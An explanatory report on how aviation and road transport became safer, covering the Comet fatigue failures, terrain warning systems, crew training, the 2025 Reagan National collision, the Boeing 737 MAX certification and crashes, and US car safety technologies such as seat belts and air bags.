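In De Havilland's own fatigue tests, a sample of the cabin had survived about 16,000 cycles of pressure. But engineers had earlier loaded the same sample to about twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. This had slightly stretched the metal around the corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers, so the tests overestimated how long the cabins of those aircraft would last.

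The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in 1958 and flew until 1980 without another break-up of this kind. Only about twenty of the original Comets had been built, too few to compare failure rates usefully, but the tank had reproduced the failure and the new design removed its cause. Manufacturers now test a complete airframe in this way, keeping its number of simulated flights well above the number flown by the busiest aircraft in service. Fatigue still caused an accident unexpectedly in 1988, when many small cracks joined up and part of the roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii after almost 90,000 flights. That accident led to closer inspection of old aircraft.

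### Flying into the ground

The TWA jet that hit the Virginia mountain was working normally. The industry calls such a crash *controlled flight into terrain*. The FAA responded within weeks by ordering airlines to fit a ground-proximity warning system, which engineers had already developed. The system measured the plane's height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if that height shrank too fast.

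The original ground proximity warning system could not detect a mountain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet turned the wrong way near Cali, Colombia, and hit a ridge about 12 seconds after the alarm sounded, killing 159 people. Engineers were already working on a better version, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can give about a minute's warning. The FAA required it on US airliners by 2005.

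*AeroSafety World* (2009), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reported that no aircraft with a working version of the new system had ever crashed into terrain. Over the previous four years, there had been ten such crashes, even though fewer than 10% of the world's commercial jets lacked the system.

If the system made no difference, about nine of the ten crashes should have involved aircraft that had it. Airlines without it may have been less careful in other ways, or flown to more dangerous airports. Suppose that this made their jets 20 times as likely to hit terrain, and that they made 10% of flights. The chance that all ten crashes would involve their aircraft would still be only about 1 in 40:

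(0.1 × 20 / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9))¹⁰ ≈ 0.024

So the system very probably prevented many crashes. Its perfect record ended in July 2010, when an Airblue jet hit hills near Islamabad and killed all 152 people on board. The captain ignored the system's repeated warnings, and the first officer urged him to turn but did not take over.

### Training crews to speak up

Several crashes in the 1970s had also involved sound aircraft and experienced pilots. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet was so absorbed by a faulty indicator light that nobody noticed the plane descending into the Everglades. At Tenerife in 1977 a KLM captain began his takeoff without clearance while another Boeing 747 was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the runway was clear, and the captain said yes. The collision killed 583 people. In 1978 a United crew at Portland, Oregon, ran out of fuel while investigating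 a landing-gear problem, though the flight engineer had mentioned how little was left.

NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a training course in 1981. This kind of training, called *crew resource management*, teaches captains to share out tasks and ask for opinions, and junior crew to challenge a captain clearly. Crews practise this in a simulator and then discuss a recording of the session. In 1989 a United jet lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa. Captain Al Haynes, his crew and an off-duty instructor steered it to a crash landing by varying the engines' thrust. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, and Haynes gave much of the credit to the training.

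One remarkable landing can't show how many crashes the training has prevented. In 2001, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training. They found that crews generally liked the courses, learned from them and often worked together better in simulators, but they could not establish an effect on accidents. Any effect is hard to isolate because airlines introduced the training gradually, alongside better warning systems and new aircraft, and because crashes were too rare for researchers to compare trained and untrained crews. The case for the training therefore depends mostly on how crews behave in simulators.

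### What came from better machines

Much of the improvement came from better technology and testing rather than from crashes. Jet engines fail much less often than the large piston engines they replaced, and they let aircraft climb above much of the bad weather. Radio beams, and later satellites, helped pilots determine their position more precisely. Manufacturers fire birds into engines on test stands and break off fan blades at full speed, so they can find many faults before an airline buys the engine.

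The timing suggests that these machines deserve substantial credit. *Airline Safety* found that the death risk per flight fell about tenfold between the early 1960s and 1977–86. Most of that period came before confidential reporting and crew training, and all of it came before airlines pooled their flight data.

Simulators also replaced dangerous training in real aircraft. Instructors used to shut down engines in flight to see how pilots coped, and some of those flights crashed. Boeing counts 42 fatal accidents since 1959 on flights for training, testing, delivery and similar purposes, none of them in the last ten years.

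Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that over the past decade, the newest generation of aircraft had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, roughly a third of the previous generation's rate. In these newer aircraft, computers stop pilots from stalling or banking too steeply in normal operation. Airbus pioneered this technology in airliners and sells it, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The computers probably don't account for the whole difference, because the older aircraft are more likely to fly for poorer airlines or carry freight.

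Nobody has worked out how much of the improvement came from learning from accidents and how much from better machines. The two are hard to separate because engineers often built devices such as terrain warnings in response to crashes, but needed advances in electronics to make them work. The record is strong evidence that learning from failure can make particular kinds of crash rarer, but much weaker evidence that it could have made airlines this safe on its own.

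### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. It was the first major US airline crash in nearly 16 years.

The helicopter was following Route 4, an official path along the river that crossed below the approach to runway 33. Helicopters there had to stay at or below 200 feet. One flying at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and less if it strayed over the water. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

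The controller was relying on *visual separation*, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. The helicopter's instructor twice said he had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it among the lights. When the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, someone on board pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that one controller was handling both airliners and helicopters that night, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies shortly before the collision.

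Analysts later found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The FAA already had the radar data, but it had no agreed definition of how close was too close. Most of these passes could have been legal, because pilots using visual separation may fly closer than usual. FAA software automatically flagged risky encounters and produced 874 reports for the area over three years. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of the encounters as a near-collision. Each safe pass also gave controllers another reason to expect that visual separation would work.

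Other data made the airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can order the pilots to climb or descend. Near Reagan National it had issued 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But to limit false alarms near runways, the system does not give these orders below 900 feet, so it could not record one at the height of the collision. It gives simpler traffic alerts at lower heights, but about half the airliners using the airport did not save them for analysis.

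The organisations involved also had different information. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, studied its own pilots' reports and alerts but had no access to the FAA's radar measurements. About 79% of the helicopter flights on these routes near the airport were military, but the Army did not take part in the shared data programme. It also had no programme for analysing its own helicopters' flight data, and the battalion that regularly flew there had no hazard reports on file about the routes. Helicopter operators often did not learn that they had triggered an alarm in an airliner, though one operator changed its procedures once it found out.

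These data look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, but the FAA also had warnings from controllers. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, controllers at the tower formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and members recalled hearing no explanation from senior managers for why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark places with a high collision risk on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for traffic on the ground. FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one for Washington. Some staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

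About six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts.

Better equipment might also have prevented the collision. The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require cockpit displays of other aircraft's broadcast positions, and the FAA had declined as recently as November 2024. In a simulation of the accident, such a system warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The real crew had about 20 seconds' warning, and it included no spoken information about where to look.

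### The price

Boeing counts 30,434 deaths aboard commercial jets from 1959 to 2025 and another 1,282 on the ground or in other aircraft. This understates how many people died while the industry learned to fly safely, because it omits deaths in propeller aircraft, Soviet-built jets and the Air India crash. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, from which the industry learned different lessons.

About 96% of these people were on board. Passengers had chosen to fly, but few could have judged the risk, which was about 39 times as high per boarding in 1968–77 as in 2018–22. Pilots and cabin crew faced that risk every working day. Later passengers received most of the benefit. Airlines carried nearly five billion passengers in 2025 (Masson, 2026, *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety*). At the 1968–77 rate, about 14,000 of them would have died.

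People outside the aircraft had no choice about the risk. Cargo jets have killed more people outside the aircraft (398) than on board (289). In 2025 the MD-11 crash at Louisville killed 11 people on the ground, and a cargo Boeing 747 slid off a runway in Hong Kong and killed two men in a patrol car.

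## Why did certification miss the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX?

Airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX in May 2017, almost fifty years after the first 737s began carrying passengers. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading to new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had missed this danger during nearly five years of certification, partly because its rules concentrated on what Boeing had changed, and Boeing had not changed the sensor.

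### Approving a changed aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must issue a *type certificate*, its finding that the design meets the safety rules. A manufacturer that later changes the aircraft can apply to amend the certificate instead of seeking a new one, and the changed version is called a *derivative design*. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

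The US *changed product rule* determines which safety rules a new version of an already certified aircraft must meet. Parts that the manufacturer changes, and any parts those changes affect, must normally meet the latest rules. The rest can stay under the older ones. Even a changed part can stay under an older rule if meeting the new one would be impractical or add little to safety.

This is a sensible way to use a service record. Millions of flights are better evidence about a wing than new calculations, and redesigning a proven part can introduce new faults. Fully reviewing every derivative aircraft would also discourage manufacturers from making modest improvements, such as fitting a better engine.

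Boeing kept the 737's old system of cockpit warnings, arguing that a new one might confuse pilots who already flew the previous model. That argument is weaker when the pilots are new to the 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, pointed out in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and that the first officer in the Ethiopian crash had gone straight to the MAX without flying an earlier 737.

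### From larger engines to MCAS

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines to save fuel. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount them further forward and higher than the old ones. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the *angle of attack*) was high, the engine casings produced extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tended to raise the nose further. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

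MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. That version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high.

Boeing found in flight tests that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The tail has less effect at low speed, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall slowly without unusual g-force. A false angle-of-attack reading could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, and MCAS could start again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

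The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Boeing had added MCAS to an existing system that ran on one flight computer, and Boeing's hazard analysis did not call for more redundancy. The FAA expects manufacturers to make more serious failures rarer. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in extreme manoeuvres. If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", the rules would not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

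A hazardous failure should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing met this target by assuming that the aircraft would spend only a thousandth of its time in the relevant kind of flying:

10⁻³ (time in that kind of flying) × 10⁻⁴ (failure rate per hour) = 10⁻⁷

On this reasoning, the failure itself could happen as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not a standard way to show that a system was safe.

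### Four seconds to respond

The hazard rating also depended on how quickly pilots were expected to react. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in those four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that easily. The stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees in a little more than nine seconds.

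The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. Unlike airline pilots, test pilots know which fault is coming, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer. A failed sensor would also set off several other alarms, which could distract a crew from the moving stabiliser.

Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds was too short. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

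Boeing also judged that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than a single activation, because it assumed pilots would fully undo each one. It assessed the safety of the high-speed version of MCAS, but reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the more powerful version that airlines received.

Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. It wanted existing 737 pilots to qualify for the MAX through a short computer course, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Boeing also talked Lion Air out of training its pilots in a simulator, according to sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

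In early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that set the training requirements did not fully understand the system. FAA staff had worried that the MAX's many small changes might together require more training. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require anyone to consider the changes' combined effect, and the FAA accepted this.

### Boeing's employees checked Boeing's work

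The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the certification work on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing.

Most aviation authorities delegate work in this way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think the amount of delegation alone made the MAX unsafe. The greater problem was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to realise it needed close attention. The US transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version but key certification engineers did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA first reviewed MCAS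 in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

### What fifty years of service could show

The changed product rule did not call for a new review of the angle-of-attack sensors, because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. The sensors did affect MCAS, however, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that future reviews also cover the parts "affecting a change".

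On the previous 737, a bad angle-of-attack reading could set off false warnings, and years of service had shown roughly how often the sensors failed and that crews could usually cope. On the MAX, the same failure could also make software repeatedly push the nose down, which could be fatal. No earlier 737 had flown with that combination of sensor and software. Most of the design was unchanged, but a service record is evidence only for the parts and interactions that stay the same.

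### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX with a refurbished one, which read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the moving stabiliser or the switches.

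This was a near miss, and the next crew never learned how their colleagues had survived it. After they took off from Jakarta the following morning, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes into the flight, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after it left Addis Ababa. The pilots switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the FAA had instructed after the first crash. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the hand wheel.

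### The months between

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin instructing pilots to treat the problem as a *runaway stabiliser*, a known fault with an existing checklist. The FAA made the instructions compulsory the next day. They did not mention the MCAS software, which Boeing told airlines about a few days later. In late November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that fixing the software might take about six weeks.

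In December the FAA estimated that a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life if Boeing never repaired MCAS and pilots had only the new instructions. The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected a repair by July 2019.

On the FAA's figures, the risk during the wait was fairly small. If about 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, the expected number of crashes was:

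15 × (400 × 7/12) / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.024

That is a chance of about 1 in 40, but the FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. By then two Lion Air crews were known to have faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot. If half of all crews had failed to respond correctly, the expected number of crashes before July would have been about 1.2.

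The FAA also had reason to doubt that written instructions would be enough. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, it had ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a particular alarm sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major US airline's 737 when the alarm sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks.

In February 2019, the FAA described the Lion Air crash to leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure as a "one-off". Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs, bringing the fleet to 387. The committee called the decision to keep the planes flying a gamble with public safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that, after a fatal crash, the FAA could accept only 10 to 25% of the risk it normally tolerates while an aircraft awaits repair.

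### How dangerous was the MAX?

Based on deliveries, the MAX made an estimated 420,000 flights before it was grounded. Airlines had about 240 MAXs at the time of the first crash and 387 at the second. If the fleet grew steadily from its first passenger flight to the first crash, and steadily again until the second, it flew for about 290 aircraft-years. The estimate assumes that each aircraft made four flights a day.

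The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in 420,000 flights, or about 4.8 per million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate at one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, or at most 0.4 per million, so the MAX's rate was at least 12 times the average.

Two crashes are too few to measure the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 17 per million, or between roughly 1.5 and 50 times the worldwide rate. But bad luck alone was an unlikely explanation. An aircraft with the worldwide rate would have had 0.17 crashes on average in that many flights, and its chance of having two or more would have been:

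1 − e^(−0.17) × (1 + 0.17) ≈ 0.013

This is about 1 in 80. The statistical evidence was much weaker after the Lion Air crash. The MAX had then made about 250,000 flights, and an aircraft of average safety would have had roughly a 1 in 10 chance of at least one fatal crash by that point. The crash rate alone could not have justified grounding the MAX. The cause of the crash was stronger evidence. Within weeks, the FAA knew that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and that every MAX had the same software.

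### Who was to blame?

Investigators agreed that MCAS was central to both crashes, but they differed over how much blame the pilots, the mechanics and the regulators deserved.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor and the lack of information about MCAS. They also blamed the workshop that had set the sensor wrongly, the incomplete report from the previous flight and poor coordination between the two pilots. They found no valid proof that the mechanic had tested the new sensor, because the photographs he supplied showed a different aircraft.

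Ethiopian investigators put almost all the blame on MCAS and Boeing, and said the sensor failed because of an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing is American, agreed that MCAS had pushed the aircraft down. But it thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and it complained that the Ethiopians had written too little about the crew's actions, including their failure to control the aircraft's speed. French investigators raised similar objections.

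The American reviews also disagreed about Boeing's conduct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule did not adequately address how systems interact or how small changes add up. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also found, in 2021, that both had followed the established process. But it criticised the FAA's guidance and the poor communication between the FAA and Boeing, and doubted that the Boeing employees who approved the work were independent enough.

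The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and accused Boeing of concealing information under pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Democratic staff wrote its report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing confirmed part of the accusation in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, admitting that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training board about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.

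These explanations are compatible. Under a better rule, the FAA might have examined the sensor and MCAS together, but it would still have needed accurate information from Boeing.

### The grounding and the repair

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA grounded it two days after China did and did not let it fly again until November 2020, 20 months later.

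The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It normally acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also made the two flight computers check each other, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Pilots now must train in a simulator before flying the MAX.

Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that, when the FAA was testing the repair, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

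Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, gives the FAA more control over the company employees who approve work on the agency's behalf, and orders a review of the assumptions about how pilots react. It also directs the FAA to improve the changed product rule so that reviewers consider how a change affects the whole aircraft.

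That last reform has been slow. The FAA set up a committee on the rule in April 2024, and the committee was still producing recommendations in July 2026, according to the FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026). In mid-2026, the inspector general still listed its 2021 recommendation to update the rule as open. In June 2026, the FAA also proposed other changes to its certification standards, which it expects will make approving new and changed aircraft faster and cheaper without reducing safety.

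### A door plug without bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The plug filled an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Everyone on board survived, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

The NTSB found that four bolts were missing from the door plug. Boeing's workers had removed the plug to repair rivets and had not put the bolts back, and nobody had recorded the work. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory staff properly.

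This was a production fault unrelated to MCAS. An older 737 model had used the same kind of door plug for years, and the design was sound if workers fitted the bolts. A good service record is evidence that an aircraft is safe only if the factory builds it as designed, so the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could make each month while the company improved its quality control.

### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

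Approval of the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, took much longer than Boeing had planned. The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*) and the MAX 10 that October. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights for the MAX 10. The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first MAX 10 in 2027.

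*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Congress had earlier waived an important requirement for the MAX 7 and MAX 10. The law would have required both aircraft to have a modern cockpit warning system if the FAA approved them after 2022, but Congress ordered other safety improvements instead.

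One of the improvements is a system that helps detect false angle-of-attack readings. Another lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings, which added to the confusion in both crashes. Airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash, to add the improvements to the MAXs they already fly.

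## How did cars become safer, and how much came from studying crashes?

Investigators traced both MAX crashes to one piece of software, but nobody can examine every road crash so thoroughly. Road crashes kill about 100 people a day in the United States. Car safety researchers therefore rely mostly on statistics, comparing thousands of crashes to find which cars, roads and laws save lives.

### A century of falling death rates

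Americans usually measure exposure on the road in vehicle miles (one vehicle driven one mile). In the table below, the figures up to 2024 come from the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The 2025 estimate comes from *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the federal safety standards for cars.

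| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 20,771 | 16.98 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The traffic fatality rate was about 1.02 in the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). More than four million people died on American roads between 1900 and 2024, including many pedestrians and children who had little say in the risk.

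Congress first authorised federal safety standards for cars in 1966. By then the death rate had fallen by two-thirds since 1925. It fell by about 2.7% a year over that period and by about 2.6% a year from 1966 to 2024, so the long-term trend doesn't show when regulation began. In the early decades, cities installed traffic lights, states paved roads, and manufacturers introduced hydraulic brakes, safety glass and enclosed metal bodies. Nobody knows how much each contributed.

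The steady trend doesn't prove that the standards were useless. The earlier improvements may have been running out, since the rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966.

### Designing for the crash

For most of that time, officials and manufacturers treated crashes as the fault of bad drivers and tried to prevent them through education and policing. A few researchers instead studied what injures the people inside a car once a crash has begun. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot, set up a project at Cornell University that collected injury records from crashes. By the mid-1950s these records showed that people thrown out of cars were much more likely to die, and manufacturers began fitting stronger door latches.

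The lawyer Ralph Nader brought such findings to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). It described the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the car and a rigid steering column, for example, could crush the driver's chest. The book is best known for its attack on the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, although a federal study in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than similar cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Congress passed two safety laws within months.

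William Haddon, a public health doctor, was the first head of the agency that later became NHTSA. The CDC history *Motor-Vehicle Safety* describes how he looked at the person, the vehicle and the surroundings before, during and after a crash. If a drunk driver hits a lamp post, police might have stopped the driver beforehand, a seat belt or breakaway post could reduce the injuries, and a fast ambulance could save the driver's life afterwards. Engineers using this framework can make a crash survivable without first working out how to make people drive well.

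The first federal standards took effect in January 1968. Since 1975, a national database has recorded every fatal crash on public roads, and in 1979 the government began investigating a sample of other crashes in detail. It also began publishing crash-test results that year, so that buyers could compare cars.

### Where 613,501 lives saved comes from

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated for NHTSA that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Nobody can identify the people who were saved, so Kahane calculated the number by working backwards from those who died.

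NHTSA had evaluated each technology separately, usually by comparing vehicles built just before and just after a model received it. For drivers in one type of head-on crash, these evaluations found that:

- steering columns that absorb energy cut deaths by 12.1%;
- lap-and-shoulder belts then cut the remaining deaths by 42%;
- air bags cut what was left by 25.3%.

If 1,000 unbelted drivers would have died in cars with none of these, the number who would die with all three is:

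1,000 × (1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.253) ≈ 381

Kahane reversed this calculation by assuming that for every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in modern cars, another 619 survived because of the three technologies. Repeating this for all the recorded deaths and technologies gave the total.

| Technology | Estimated lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 |
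| Frontal air bags | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 |
| Safer instrument panels and padding for the head | 34,477 |
| Side protection, including side air bags | 32,288 |
| Others | 52,041 |

More than half of the total comes from seat belts, which work only if people wear them. In 1983, just 14% of drivers did. States began requiring people to wear belts in 1984, and the estimated number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 that year to 11,300 in 1988. Most of these belts had been in the cars for years, unused. Kahane counts the lives they saved as a benefit of vehicle technology, but the sudden increase came from laws about driver behavior.

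The total also assumes that people would have driven just as much, and in the same way, without the technology. Kahane acknowledges that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing. NHTSA was also evaluating its own standards. Still, the before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that particular devices work, because a car model usually changes little from one year to the next and there are enough crashes to compare the two versions.

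### How air bags stopped killing children

Air bags are the clearest example of a complete cycle of failure and repair. Federal rules required them to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier. To catch it in time, manufacturers made the bags inflate with great force.

That force could kill someone who was too close. A rear-facing seat put a baby's head inches from the passenger air bag. Braking before a crash could throw an unbelted child against the dashboard just as the bag inflated. Short drivers were also at risk because they sat close to the wheel. In September 1995, an air bag in California killed a five-month-old girl who was properly strapped in, in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 miles an hour.

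NHTSA recognised part of the danger early and warned parents about child seats and air bags in 1991, two years before investigators confirmed the first death of a child, according to its *Special Crash Investigations*. Its investigators then looked for every suspected case, examined the car and the injuries, and worked out where the person had been when the bag inflated. By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 1,664 people, but it had also identified 31 children, 19 drivers and one adult passenger killed by them. The ratio was much worse on the passenger side, where air bags had saved an estimated 164 people and killed 32.

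NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) gives the confirmed deaths by year.

| Year of crash | Children | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1995 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 1996 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| 1997 | 31 | 22 | 53 |
| 1998 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 1999 | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| 2001 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2004 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 2006 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The quickest remedy was to move children to the back seat. In 1996, NHTSA, manufacturers, insurers and safety groups began a national campaign. That year 16% of parents surveyed said they carried infants in the front, and four years later only 1% did. In 1997 NHTSA began allowing a gentler test, so manufacturers could use less powerful bags, and they redesigned most air bags for the 1998 and 1999 models. Later models added sensors that can switch off the passenger air bag or inflate it less forcefully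 when a child is in the seat.

Both remedies probably helped. Deaths halved between 1998 and 1999, when most cars with air bags still had the old design, so the campaign probably caused much of that fall. Passenger air bags killed 0.24 children per million vehicle-years in 1997 models but only 0.07 in 1998 models, which suggests that the new design helped too. Some of this difference may also come from the campaign, since the 1997 models were on the road for longer before parents changed their habits. Later studies found no clear loss of protection for adults with the new design.

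By January 2008, NHTSA had confirmed 284 deaths from air bags, including 180 children, and estimated that air bags had saved 25,782 people. Investigators later confirmed two deaths in 2007 crashes and one in 2008, and NHTSA stopped publishing regular counts. The correction worked because people kept dying by the same mechanism in similar cars, so investigators could recognise it and engineers could apply one remedy to millions of vehicles. Even so, the redesign came about seven years after the first death.

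### Roads, laws and ambulances

Better cars explain only part of the fall in deaths. For people inside cars and light trucks, the death rate per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, leaving 19% of the original risk. By Kahane's estimate, vehicle technology alone would have left 44% of that risk, and everything else alone would have left 43%:

0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19

On these figures, vehicle technology and other causes contributed almost equally, but at different times. Most of the improvement from other causes came between 1965 and 1975, as the large generation born after the Second World War grew out of its riskiest driving years and states completed many of the new motorways. Vehicle technology, including seat belts, accounted for most of the improvement after 1983.

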